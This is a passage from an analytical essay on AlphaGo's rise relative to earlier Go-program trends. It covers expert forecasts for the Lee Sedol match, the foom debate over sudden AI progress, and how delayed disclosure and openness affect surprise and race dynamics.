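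The rivals then needed more than a year to catch up with professionals, even with DeepMind's paper to learn from. In June 2016 Hajin Lee, a 3-dan professional, beat Crazy Stone on even terms, and that summer Zen still took two handicap stones when it beat 6-dan professionals, according to computer-go.info. The Densei-sen organisers first had the programs play without a handicap in March 2017, seventeen months after the match in London. That delay roughly measures DeepMind's lead, which would probably have been longer if DeepMind had not published its method.

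### Adjusting for hardware, data and people

Brundage argued that not all of AlphaGo's improvement over earlier programs should count as progress in methods, because DeepMind had also used more hardware, data and people. He preferred to track several records, such as one for small projects on ordinary machines and another for large teams with large clusters. Under this approach, AlphaGo's distributed version and Crazy Stone belong to different records.

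Hardware is the easiest of the three to estimate. Brundage found no other Go program that ran on more than about 36 CPUs, and the match version of AlphaGo had 1,202, which is five doublings. In Grace's data, older programs gained about 100 Elo points per doubling, with smaller gains at the top, while DeepMind's tests suggest that AlphaGo gained about 55. Five doublings are worth roughly 275 to 500 points, or one to two dan. Subtracting these from the match version's five-dan lead leaves three or four dan, which puts AlphaGo two to three years ahead.

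This calculation has errors in both directions. It ignores AlphaGo's 176 GPUs, which did most of the computation for its networks and which Crazy Stone did not use. But growth in hardware had always helped Go programs, so some of AlphaGo's extra processors only continued the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* quotes Grace's finding that, across the fields she studied, better algorithms had contributed between 50% and 100% as much as better hardware.

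Brundage made the hardware look more important than it was. He wrote that AlphaGo with 48 CPUs and a single GPU would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen. But that version probably had a low rating because its single GPU was a bottleneck.

AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of KGS games. Brundage suspected that this data had helped, although he had not checked what other programs used. It cannot explain much of the difference, because the Edinburgh and Facebook networks had also learned from human games. Only DeepMind had the self-play games used to train its value network, and generating them depended on hardware and method.

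Differences in staffing are harder to adjust for. According to Grace, individuals or pairs had built nine of the leading programs of 2013, including Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi, and university groups had built five more. Brundage compared DeepMind's team with those behind Deep Blue and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, and noted that Silver and Huang knew a great deal about Go and Go programming. He thought the size of the effort made the result somewhat less remarkable.

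Whether the small projects are a fair baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. They were the only baseline available for predicting when a program would beat a professional, and by that baseline AlphaGo came early. To judge whether DeepMind's ideas were unusually powerful, the right comparison would be with other large Go projects, but there were none. The closest was Facebook's, in which one or two researchers used the published neural-network method and a good deal of hardware. In less than a year their program reached 5 dan, slightly below the best older programs, so the published method alone did not take a small team to AlphaGo's level. But Facebook's project lacked both a value network and a large team, and it is unclear from its record which of the two mattered more.

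### From one AlphaGo to the next

DeepMind later measured the differences in strength between AlphaGo versions in handicap stones. David Silver gave the figures in May 2017 in Wuzhen, China, where AlphaGo was playing Ke Jie, and Andy Okun reported them to American players. AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to the best earlier programs, which had reached 6 dan. AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, and AlphaGo Master, the 2017 version, could give AlphaGo Lee three.

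At 0.84 stones a year, each step of three stones would have taken 3.6 years. AlphaGo Lee appeared five months after AlphaGo Fan, which put it another 3.2 years ahead of the old trend. AlphaGo Master appeared about ten months later, at the start of 2017, and won 60 games in a row against top professionals. AI Impacts revises its expected rate after two jumps in a row, but not after one, so it would have judged AlphaGo Master against the new, much faster rate and would not have considered it abrupt.

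More hardware cannot explain the last improvement, from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master, since Master used a tenth of the computation and ran on one machine. This weakens Brundage's suggestion that AlphaGo's strength owed a great deal to its enormous cluster. DeepMind may have needed the cluster to reach that strength initially, but a year later it had a much stronger program that ran without one.

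Silver warned that these stones do not necessarily equal handicap stones between people. Added together, the three steps put AlphaGo Master ten stones above a 6 dan. A top professional is only about three stones above a 6 dan, so by this count AlphaGo Master could have given Ke Jie a seven-stone handicap, which is very hard to believe. In 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo won two of three games against KataGo, a later and very strong program, with a handicap of only two stones. Professionals in Wuzhen suggested that the figures were inflated because AlphaGo plays slackly when it is ahead, so a version that starts with three extra stones gives its opponent many chances to catch up.

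### What Go says about sudden progress in AI

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the economist Robin Hanson, arguing that a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. They called this "foom". In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and was stronger than every earlier version. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence for his side.

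Yudkowsky made three points. Centuries of human knowledge about Go had proved unnecessary, although Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than a program's basic design. One laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else without buying specialised parts from other firms. And in two years, programs had gone from a point where "nobody has come close to winning against a professional" to playing far better than any human. Most of his earlier argument had concerned AI that improves itself, but this very fast gain had happened without self-improvement. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go's fixed rules made self-play possible. He also said he would have lost money betting against progress this fast.

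The record before AlphaGo does not support the starting point of that two-year climb, because in 2014 the best programs were one or two stones behind the weakest professionals. AI Impacts instead describes a climb of more than 30 years from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human, though its dates are rough. Programs rarely played in human tournaments, so it relies on informed guesses that they passed beginners sometime before 1987. It chose 2017 as the end date because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie that year and a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him.

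Programs spent most of those 30 years in the amateur ranks. There are 35 steps from 30 kyu to 6 dan and only about three more to top professional level. At 0.84 dan a year, a program at 6 dan in March 2014 would have reached that level in late 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, about a year and a half earlier. People who noticed only the professionals' defeats saw programs go from hopeless to unbeatable, but even steady progress would have taken programs from 6 dan to top professional level in three or four years.

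The rise in playing strength after 2015 is better evidence for Yudkowsky. The trend gives no reason to expect a program that could give AlphaGo Lee handicap stones within a year of the Seoul match, even if the number of stones is overstated.

Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes another argument from Yudkowsky, that AlphaGo contained few new ideas "and yet it broke trends on Go performance", so a series of small technical steps need not produce a smooth graph of ability. DeepMind's tests partly support this, since the policy network and the value network each added hundreds of Elo points. But those are at least two steps, and by January 2016 policy networks were also improving the ranks of Zen and Facebook's program.

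Issawiki also discusses whether progress was sudden inside DeepMind, or only looked sudden because outsiders saw only the finished program. There is little evidence either way. Matthews heard in February 2015 that DeepMind had a machine of about 3 dan on the British scale, and eight months later AlphaGo was beating a professional. That gain of several stones was much faster than the public trend. No record of the versions in between is public, so the gain may have come in many small steps.

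Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued against Yudkowsky in a written discussion in 2021. Using Grace's data, he put the earlier rate of improvement at about one stone a year and the programs of 2012 at 4 or 5 dan. DeepMind estimated that AlphaGo Fan, nearly four years later, was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones coming from extra hardware. Christiano concluded that AlphaGo Fan was close to the earlier trend, and he thought an expert's bad forecast should count for little against this record. He argued that progress in Go could speed up because so few people had worked on it before, whereas industries with heavy investment have usually exhausted the easy gains and advance more evenly.

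Christiano conceded more about AlphaGo Zero. He first estimated that it was about six years ahead of schedule. He then compared Elo ratings and found it 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At the normal rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead. After allowing for hardware and for the way self-play inflates ratings, he settled on about ten years. The two men agreed more on the facts than the tone of their argument suggests. Christiano was right that AlphaGo Fan was close to the trend, but by his own final estimate the programs of the next two years were far above it.

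Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the measure after the event because they made the progress look predictable. Christiano answered that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of earlier progress predated AlphaGo, which Grace's 2013 paper confirms. Yudkowsky also doubted the old programs' amateur ranks, which he thought might hold only under special conditions such as fast games. Zen earned its 5 dan rank in 2011 at 15 seconds a move, but the slower Densei-sen games put the programs at about the same level, so his doubt seems misplaced. His more general worry about the choice of scale was justified, since AlphaGo Fan was on schedule by one measure and more than four years ahead by another.

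On Hanson's view, even a jump of 20 years in Go would reveal little about general AI. He replied in 2016 that a small team working in secret can often improve one product, such as a Go program, a great deal in one step. An AI that could do most of the work in an economy would instead resemble a whole nation, whose progress is much steadier because it is the sum of innumerable small improvements by many firms. In 2017 he described AlphaGo Zero as one more simple, general tool, impressive but unlikely to be the last one needed.

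Hanson's position is consistent with everything in the Go record, partly because it rules out so little. He said he would change his mind if he saw a formal dataset of software projects showing that some kinds of AI program advance in bigger and more general steps than other software. AI Impacts' collection is a small start on such a dataset. Besides chess, it includes image recognition, where AlexNet, the neural network that won the main competition in 2012, did not amount to a jump of ten years' progress. But AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to judge it by.

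## How Go experts judged the five games, and the test against Lee Sedol

The records of the five formal games against Fan Hui let Go players judge AlphaGo by its moves as well as its ratings. Most of the professionals who reviewed the games thought AlphaGo was very good but expected it to lose its March match against Lee Sedol, which it won four games to one.

### What the reviewers saw

Neither Toby Manning, the referee, nor Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, could tell from the moves which player was AlphaGo. In the reactions that Scientific American republished, Manning explained that most programs play many sensible moves and then suddenly stop making sense, whereas AlphaGo's moves stayed sensible. Only its use of time struck him as inhuman. On reflection, Diamond thought it natural that a program trained on human games would play like a human.

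Myungwan Kim, a 9-dan professional, reviewed the games at length in an online broadcast. The day after the announcement, he told the American Go E-Journal, in *Myungwan Kim 9P to Analyze Fan Hui-AlphaGo games this Friday* (2016), that he was shocked and that the program might beat him, but not Lee. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s AlphaGo “plays just like a human,” says top ranked Go player* (2016) reported his verdict after the broadcast. Kim compared AlphaGo's patient, gentle style to that of Japanese players. He thought its great weakness was that it did not understand *sente*, the initiative a player gains with a move the opponent has to answer. But he also considered it fearless, and said it made a bold choice in the fifth game that many people would have avoided.

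A forecaster on the prediction site Good Judgment Open listed more of Kim's points. AlphaGo read ahead well and did not avoid *ko*, a fight in which the players keep recapturing the same point. But it followed common patterns too closely and had trouble judging the value of a particular stone.

Manning's notes in Diamond's special issue give examples. In the second game, AlphaGo played a long, well-known corner sequence, which it had to work out for itself because it had no library of openings. It made a mistake there, and Fan missed a reply that would have captured six stones. In the third game, it gave away a very large corner for too little in return, and one safe move by Fan should have settled the game, but he overreached. In the fourth, it made an attack that was good locally but useless on the board as a whole, because the wall it built faced an area where Fan was already strong.

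Diamond's own conclusions were milder. He thought AlphaGo sometimes played unnecessary forcing moves, and that it became cautious when ahead and aggressive when behind, but he saw no other obvious weakness. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who commented on the Seoul match, told the American Go E-Journal that the openings had been too orthodox, and too simple for Black, who has to make up White's 7.5 compensation points.

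The reviewers disagreed about AlphaGo's rank. Lee put it at the top of the amateur scale and thought he could give it one or two stones. Mi Yuting, a Chinese world champion, compared it to a youngster training to become a professional, while another world champion, Shi Yue, thought it had already reached professional level. The lower estimates are hard to reconcile with AlphaGo's eight wins in ten games against a professional, unless Fan had fallen below the usual standard. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo*, some players suggested that years of competing mainly in Europe had dulled his play.

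### The rival programmers' replies

Developers of other Go programs were more impressed, at least by the technique. In the mailing-list thread about the paper by Silver and colleagues, David Fotland ranked the breakthrough with the invention of Monte Carlo tree search and expected several strong programs to be using similar methods within a year. Simon Lucas, a researcher at the University of Essex, struggled to think of another mature, contested AI problem in which a new system had improved so much on the old ones. Ingo Althöfer, a mathematician, said he had advised a colleague a year earlier against making neural networks a central topic of a research proposal, and called this the worst failure of intuition in his mathematical life.

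Few of the experts concluded that Lee would lose. Petr Baudiš, who had helped write Pachi, said he would bet on Lee "any time" if Lee studied the weaknesses of computers. Programs based on Monte Carlo search were bad at long capturing races, in which each player tries to be first to capture the other's surrounded group. Baudiš saw nothing in the paper that would fix this. He thought AlphaGo just had good enough intuition to avoid most such positions, but Lee was famous for complicated fights.

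Aja Huang answered that AlphaGo had read out such a race in the fourth game, as Kim's commentary showed. He also pointed to its wins over Crazy Stone and Zen with four-stone handicaps, which suggested that it was much better at tactics. Baudiš replied that those programs were bad at capturing races too, so they would not have punished AlphaGo's mistakes. This was a good objection to the tournament results. Hideki Kato made a related point, saying that small-board Go events in 2012 had shown that only strong opponents could exploit these weaknesses. He also wondered why Google had not published the informal games, since the two that AlphaGo lost would have been far more informative.

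### Predictions for the match

According to Go Magic, the only doubt Lee admitted was whether he would win 5–0 or 4–1, though by the eve of the match he had begun to think a clean sweep would be difficult. Jaeho Yang, secretary general of the Korean Baduk Association (*baduk* is Korean for Go), told the British Go Association that AlphaGo might win one or two games because Lee had never played a strong program.

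| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Lee Sedol | Lee, 5–0 or 4–1 |
| Jaeho Yang | Lee, with one or two wins for AlphaGo |
| Myungwan Kim | Lee, unless AlphaGo improved greatly by March |
| Ke Jie, world champion | Less than a 5% chance for AlphaGo at its October strength |
| Hajin Lee, Korean professional | 50% each |
| Jonathan Schaeffer, computer scientist | Lee |
| Petr Baudiš, Go programmer | Lee |
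| Anders Kierulf, Go software developer | Lee, with one or two wins for AlphaGo |
| Stuart Russell, AI researcher | No confident forecast |

Ke Jie's figure is third-hand. A subscriber to the mailing list copied it from a comment on a Go blog. The figure came with a warning that the program could get stronger.

Schaeffer reasoned from chess, where Deep Blue started to beat grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took another eight years to defeat the world champion. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who plays very well but lacks experience. Still, he thought AlphaGo might reach the top within "a year or two", so he was mainly wrong about the timing. Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, told Conn that the world champion was considerably stronger than Fan. But because Fan had not won a single game, Russell could not confidently predict that human supremacy would last much longer.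 Bart Selman, another AI researcher, thought superhuman play was now quite likely within reach.

Hajin Lee seems to have given two forecasts. After going through the first four games, she told Diamond that she doubted AlphaGo was strong enough for the world's best players. She told Nature that she had since heard more about the program and was amazed by its strength, and she gave each side a 50% chance. It isn't clear what she had heard, but it made her more confident in AlphaGo than the games had.

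Amateurs mostly agreed with the professionals. Uberdude (2016), in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, asked members of a Go forum to vote. Of 113 votes, 80 were for Lee, 23 for AlphaGo and 10 for "too close to call". More than half the voters expected Lee to lose one game at most. The votes are undated, so a few people may have voted after the match began.

Forecasting sites attracted people with no special knowledge of Go, many of whom relied on the professionals. One participant on Good Judgment Open put the chance of a 5–0 win for Lee at 65 to 75%. The site's question, *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), drew 571 forecasters and closed with an estimate of 98% for AlphaGo. That estimate was not a pre-match prediction, because the question closed on 12 March, when AlphaGo had already won two games and needed only one of the remaining three.

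### The match in Seoul

According to a Google DeepMind press release (2016), each side had two hours per game, twice as long as in London, and White again received 7.5 points. AlphaGo won on 9, 10, 12 and 15 March, and Lee won on 13 March. All five games ended in resignation.

Redmond believed that Lee chose an unusual opening in the first game to take AlphaGo out of its database, but it had no such database. It recognised patterns and could handle small differences from familiar positions, so Lee ended up on unfamiliar ground himself. Redmond found nothing original in AlphaGo's play that day, "just plainly strong" moves. Robohub's *Google’s Go-playing AI system beat Korean grandmaster 4 out of 5 games* (2016) quotes Lee as saying afterwards, "I didn't think AlphaGo would play the game in such a perfect manner."

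In the second game, Redmond saw that AlphaGo's openings had changed a lot since October. It played unconventional moves and put Lee under pressure from the start. Move 37, a stone on the fifth line, baffled commentators at first. AlphaGo's pattern-matching had given the move a probability of about one in ten thousand, but AlphaGo chose it after examining it in the search.

When the score was 2–0, Hyung Gu Lynn wrote in a university memo that the shock in Go circles was palpable because leading professionals, including Lee, had expected an overwhelming human victory.

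Lee started fights early in the third game, as Baudiš had recommended, and lost. In the fourth, he found a brilliant 78th move in a position where AlphaGo had been ahead. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move and lost the game in 180 moves. Go Magic reports that modern Go programs find a refutation of Lee's move, so AlphaGo could have kept its lead. Baudiš's general idea therefore had some merit, since a strange enough position could make AlphaGo collapse, but Lee produced such a position only once.

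### Five months of unseen improvement

Fan's games were five months old when Lee's match began, and DeepMind had openly been improving the program since then. On 27 January Huang told the mailing list that he was very busy preparing AlphaGo for the match, and Lee said in a statement the same day that he had heard it was getting stronger. But on 1 February Huang said he was not allowed to reveal how strong it had become. A subscriber to the list reported that Hassabis had called himself "quietly confident" at press conferences, and guessed that DeepMind already had a version at least as good as Lee.

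Outsiders could see how the program might improve, but not by how much. In *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, a review written before the match, Kierulf suggested that Google could train the value network on 100 million positions instead of 30 million, improve the simulated games, adjust the balance between the two, and use more computers. He expected the March version to be significantly stronger. He also pointed out that feeding one misplayed position back into a network trained on millions of others would do little to correct the mistake. He guessed that five months would not be enough.

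Members of the forum had the same difficulty. Uberdude started from the British 3 dan level that Matthews had reported in February 2015, and estimated that the program had reached European 8 dan or more by October. He reasonably expected smaller gains after that. Another member argued that if DeepMind had faced no deadline before the match with Fan, it would already have trained AlphaGo about as far as it could. A third observed that DeepMind could study any number of Lee's games, while Lee had only a few of AlphaGo's old games to study.

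Fan knew more about AlphaGo than the other experts did, because after his defeat he advised DeepMind and played more games against the program before the Seoul match. He helped explain its play to the public only after the match. *Game 5* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016) combines his commentary on the last Seoul game with analysis by two 9-dan professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang.

The three also analysed some of AlphaGo's games against itself, which came out in September, according to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016). The archive at CWI dates three of these games to 29 February, nine days before Lee's first game. If DeepMind had released them at once, professionals could have looked at nearly current play instead of five-month-old games. They would probably have noticed the change in the program's openings, though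 they might still have found it hard to judge its strength, because both sides share the same weaknesses in self-play.

The professionals seem to have judged the October version fairly well. A forum member reported that GoRatings, a site that rates professionals, gave Fan about a 3% chance of winning a single game against Lee. By the Elo formula, that is a gap of about 600 points. DeepMind rated the October version 232 points above Fan, or about 370 below Lee. At that rating, it would have won about one game in ten against Lee and had about a 1% chance of winning a five-game match. The estimate is rough, since Fan's GoRatings figure was based on 11 games, the last in December 2014. But it is consistent with Kim's opinion that the October version would have needed a handicap.

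DeepMind later estimated that AlphaGo Lee, the March version, was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Fan, the October version. If Lee was right that he could give AlphaGo Fan one or two stones, then AlphaGo Lee was one or two stones stronger than he was. DeepMind's figure is probably too high, but half that gain would still have made the match roughly even. So most of the experts' error came from underestimating how much the program had improved, rather than from misreading Fan's games. They had the paper and the records of all five formal games, but could not judge from these the program that Lee was about to play.

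### Other reasons for the error

Experts probably judged the games partly by style. A slack move by a strong human player is usually a mistake. AlphaGo was designed to win by any margin, so a move that gave up points could also be a safe way to protect a lead. After his own loss to the program, Manning thought its apparent errors might have been conservative play in a game it was winning.

The same question came up in Seoul over AlphaGo's 80th move in the first game, which Younggil An, an 8-dan professional, called slack. Kierulf, in *Four More Games*, wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was removing a source of danger.

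Some of the reviewers' criticisms were correct, though. Go Magic says that today's much stronger programs confirm some of AlphaGo's errors against Fan and even rate Fan's play higher in parts of the middle game. But the reviewers were wrong to think that a program with visible faults could not beat the best players. AlphaGo won the fifth game in Seoul even though, as Fortune (2016) reported, Hassabis said it had made a big mistake early on.

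Schaeffer and Baudiš both considered experience important. In chess, people had often learned to exploit a program by playing it repeatedly, and Baudiš had seen weaker Go players do this on KGS. But Lee had never played AlphaGo before the match, and he lost three games before he found a way to beat it. His long experience against people may have misled him about which openings AlphaGo would handle badly. He might have done better in a longer series or after private practice games.

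Fan was also a poor test of AlphaGo's strength. He made serious errors in several games, and Baudiš noticed that he never created a really complicated fight. Kierulf counted only one ko in the five games, so nobody could tell how AlphaGo would handle a long one. One mailing list subscriber argued that a 5–0 score sets no upper limit on the winner's strength, since AlphaGo might have played only as well as it needed to. Another objected that some of AlphaGo's moves must really have been weak, because according to Kim it had been behind for most of the first game.

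The objection is fair, and the informal games support it. The October version of AlphaGo was much stronger than Fan, but he could still win some games against it. If it had been good enough to win 99% of their games, it would have had about a 0.4% chance of losing two or more out of ten. A forum member calculated from DeepMind's ratings that AlphaGo should win 96% of games against Fan, but the Elo formula gives 81% for the 250-point lead he used.

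Some people expected AlphaGo to win because of DeepMind's decisions rather than the games. One forum member doubted that the company would arrange such a public match, for a million dollars, if it expected to lose. Kierulf noticed that Google had chosen both the opponent and the date. In hindsight these choices were useful evidence, but they weren't conclusive, because a respectable defeat would also have been good publicity. David Silver said in January that he had not bet any money on AlphaGo and that anything was possible.

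### How much a five-game match can show

The result is much stronger evidence against some of the forecasts than against others. The table gives the probability of AlphaGo winning at least four of the five games, assuming it has the same chance in each.

| Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning at least four of five |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 80% | 74% |

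If AlphaGo's chance in each game had been 5%, a result like this would have been almost impossible. Yang's estimate of one or two wins in five corresponds to a chance of about 30% per game, which would make the result unlikely but not absurd. Hajin Lee's even odds are consistent with it, since a player will do this well against an equal opponent about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for AlphaGo's true winning rate against Lee is 28% to more than 99%.

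The games were not fully independent either. Lee was learning about his opponent, and Redmond thought Lee had not played in his own style in either of the first two games. After Lee lost both, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave him a 25% chance of winning at least one of the remaining three, and he did. Later versions of AlphaGo won far more games against top professionals, which leaves little doubt that the program overtook them. But those versions were stronger than the one Lee faced, so we can't tell from their record how he would have done in a second match against the original version.

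## How much of the surprise the delayed announcement can explain

Lee Sedol had judged AlphaGo by games that were five months old. Bostrom (2017), in *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, cited Lee's statements from before and after the match. Lee expected to win "by a near landslide" based on the program's level against Fan Hui, and said he was in shock after losing. Secrecy clearly added to the surprise in March, but it is less obvious that it added much in January, when DeepMind announced Fan's defeat.

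### How steady progress can look like a leap

Suppose a developer improves a program at a steady rate r and shows it to the public once every T years. Each time outsiders see the program, it has improved by

apparent jump = r × T

If a program gains 2 dan a year and is shown publicly every month, it improves by a sixth of a dan between showings, which few people would notice. If it is shown every two years, it improves by 4 dan between showings, even though progress inside the company is just as smooth. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, applies this reasoning to language models. He argues that if companies keep improving their models internally without disclosing their progress, the eventual release will be a more abrupt shock.

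These jumps come from long gaps between disclosures rather than from delay alone. If the developer published every monthly version 110 days late, outsiders would still see smooth improvement, but the latest version they saw would be 0.6 dan weaker than the current one.

The formula also assumes that outsiders think the last version they saw is the current one. Anyone who knows the rate of progress can roughly estimate the current level from the time that has passed. Hidden steady progress therefore surprises people who underestimate the rate or do not know the project exists.

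Sometimes users experience a real jump even though the developer's progress was smooth. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that cheap copying of software rarely causes a sudden change, because users normally already have a slightly worse version. That reason doesn't apply when a developer keeps its slightly worse versions to itself.

At the earlier Go programs' rate of 0.84 dan a year, the 110-day delay was worth 0.25 dan of progress, about a twentieth of AlphaGo Fan's five-dan lead over Crazy Stone. AlphaGo was improving much faster than that. DeepMind later estimated that it gained three stones between its two matches, which at a steady rate would mean about two by 27 January. But the January announcement described AlphaGo's strength in October, so these later gains added to the surprise of Lee's defeat and not to the surprise of the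 announcement.

### The delay against the forecast error

Rémi Coulom's "maybe ten years" pointed to March 2024. AlphaGo beat Fan about eight and a half years before that, and DeepMind withheld the result for 0.30 of a year:

0.30 / 8.5 = 3.5%

If he meant leading professionals, his forecast implies a win over Fan in about 2022, and the delay equals about 5% of the error.

Even these small percentages overstate how much of the surprise the delay explains. Coulom made his forecast eighteen months before the match, so nothing DeepMind withheld after the match could have influenced it. The delay made Coulom's forecast look slightly more accurate, because dating the breakthrough to the announcement instead of the match makes the forecast's error 0.3 years smaller.

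The delay did prolong the mistake. About 22 months passed between Coulom's forecast and the announcement. For about the last three and a half months, DeepMind had strong evidence against the forecast, which hardly anyone else could see.

### What explains the other years

We can roughly divide up the error by estimating when programs would have reached the top professionals at their earlier rate of progress. The best programs were at about 6 dan in March 2014 and needed about three more dan. The estimate depends on the rate, so the table covers the four rates from the comparison with the earlier trend. Its last two columns add up to the eight years between AlphaGo's win over Lee in March 2016 and Coulom's date.

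| Earlier rate of progress | Date the trend reaches top professionals | Coulom's date minus the trend's date | The trend's date minus the Lee match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dan a year (Grace's rate for Zen) | March 2017 | 7.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 0.84 dan a year (since August 2010) | October 2017 | 6.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 0.68 dan a year (since 1997) | August 2018 | 5.6 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.36 dan a year (since mid-2011) | July 2022 | 1.7 years | 6.3 years |

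The third column measures how far Coulom's forecast was from a simple forecast from public information. This gap accounts for 70 to 88% of the error on the three longer records, but only about a fifth on the shortest. The shortest record covers the slowdown Coulom had just experienced as a programmer, so his guess was more reasonable than it looks when compared with the longer trends.

People who in 2015 still expected to wait ten years had more public evidence available. DeepMind and the Edinburgh group had published their move-choosing networks, and Matthews had reported Hassabis's talk. But few people changed their forecasts because of this evidence. One reader of Matthews's post called DeepMind's network possibly "a significant breakthrough" but added, "Probably not by 2016 though."

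Forecasters have made similar mistakes when the test was public. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts in 2021 greatly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two published tests for language models. In a follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters underestimated progress again, and experts did so by more than the others. Forecasts can therefore be far off even when no result is hidden. Secrecy may still have contributed to these errors, since companies had developed many of the tested models in private.

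The last column of the table includes everything the unseen project could explain, plus any real departure from the trend, so it is an upper limit on the project's share of the error. On the longer records it is 1 to 2.4 years, or 12 to 30% of the error, which is several times the share of the withheld result.

Outsiders did not know how many people DeepMind had put on Go, how much hardware it was using or how far the program had come. AlphaGo's extra processors added one or two dan to its strength, or 1.2 to 2.4 years of progress at 0.84 dan a year. A forecaster who had known in advance about the hardware alone might have moved the predicted date from late 2017 to 2016.

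Even if outsiders had known about DeepMind's staff and processors, they would not have known about the value network, which added about two dan to AlphaGo's strength in DeepMind's tests. It is the best candidate for an unpredictable departure from the trend.

### Three alternative histories

These causes overlap, so their shares of the surprise cannot simply be added. Another way to separate them is to imagine that DeepMind's work had become public differently and ask how much surprise would remain.

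| History | Withheld result | Unseen project | Unused public information | Departure from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| DeepMind announces on 10 October 2015 | Absent | Present | Present | Present |
| DeepMind publishes a rating every month from 2014 | Absent | Mostly absent | Present | Present |
| A small academic team gets there in the open | Absent | Absent | Present | Present, and larger |

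If DeepMind had announced Fan's defeat on 10 October 2015, experts would have learned of it 109 days earlier and been just as surprised, because Coulom, Levy and Diamond had already formed their expectations. Lee would have had 151 days to study Fan's games instead of 42, if his match had stayed on the same date. He might have prepared better, but he would still have been studying the October version of AlphaGo.

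A short statement without a paper might also have met more doubt. In the discussion of Matthews's post, one reader complained that DeepMind's 2014 paper had tested its network against rivals running below full strength, and called the introduction misleading. Without a paper, the same reader would have had reason to ask how AlphaGo had won 5–0.

Publishing a rating every month would have changed much more. DeepMind's program rose from British 3 dan, the level Matthews reported in February 2015, to about 7.7 amateur dan against Fan in October. It gained 4.7 dan in seven and a half months, or about 0.6 dan a month, nine times the earlier programs' rate. The two levels come from different scales, so these figures are very rough.

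With monthly ratings, outsiders would have seen this steep rise by the spring of 2015. If the program had reached 5 dan by May, a forecaster who extended the trend would have expected it to pass Fan in August. That forecast would have been wrong by a couple of months instead of years. People would still have been surprised, but by the speed of progress in the spring instead of a finished program in January.

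This history assumes that DeepMind's progress was smooth. If its researchers added the value network in a single month, the rating might have jumped by two dan even on a monthly chart. To help settle this, Issawiki suggests asking how many designs DeepMind tried before AlphaGo's and how good the second-best one was. A series of slightly weaker designs would mean that secrecy had hidden gradual progress, whereas a large gap between the two best designs would mean that DeepMind had seen a jump too.

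DeepMind could have published monthly ratings without revealing its method. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes similar reports from today's companies on the models they use internally, covering what the models can do, how they are used, what safety measures apply and who oversees them. Some reports would be public and others would go only to regulators.

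Suppose a university group, working in the open, had built the single-machine version of AlphaGo, which DeepMind rated only 18 Elo points below Fan Hui. One run of the training DeepMind describes, including the games for the value network, would take about 255 weeks on a single GPU or about 32 weeks on eight. A well-funded group could have managed one run but would have had little room for failed attempts.

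If a group without a large company or a huge cluster behind it had achieved the win, the group would have published results along the way, so the win might have looked less sudden. But specialists should have found it more impressive, because those resources could not have explained it. Levy also could not have blamed his error on failing to foresee Hassabis's interest in Go.

Facebook's project came closest to developing a Go program in the open. Its small team published the method and let anyone play the program on KGS, yet the program's rapid improvement persuaded few people that professionals would soon lose to a computer. Public progress evidently does not correct people's forecasts unless they follow it and extrapolate from it.

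Even a fully open project can cause a jump in playing strength if it starts late. Brundage pointed out that hardware alone moved AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength in DeepMind's tests. He wrote that if someone had first tried the same method 10 or 20 years later, faster machines might have taken it from amateur to superhuman play in one step.

Monthly ratings would have removed much more of the surprise than an announcement in October, which would have removed very little. What forecasters knew about the project therefore mattered much more than the 110-day delay. But monthly ratings would have helped only people prepared to rely on them, and the replies to Matthews suggest that many were not.

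### Bostrom on openness, and models of hidden progress

The case for disclosing more depends on what a developer discloses. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), distinguishes openness about code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A developer can be open about some of these and not others. DeepMind revealed AlphaGo's capability and method together but kept the code private.

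Bostrom's main worry is openness about code and science. If every developer has the same algorithms, the race to build very advanced AI becomes closer. A leader that needs six months to make a finished system safe can stop and do the work if it is far ahead, but if rivals are close behind, stopping may hand the lead to someone less careful. The same pressure discourages safety measures that slow a system down.

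If developers are open about what their systems can do and when they expect further advances, outsiders can plan, adapt and invest in safety where it is needed. Bostrom notes that this benefit does not require sharing technical details. Governments would also see more clearly when to take control of a project, which could be good or bad depending on the government.

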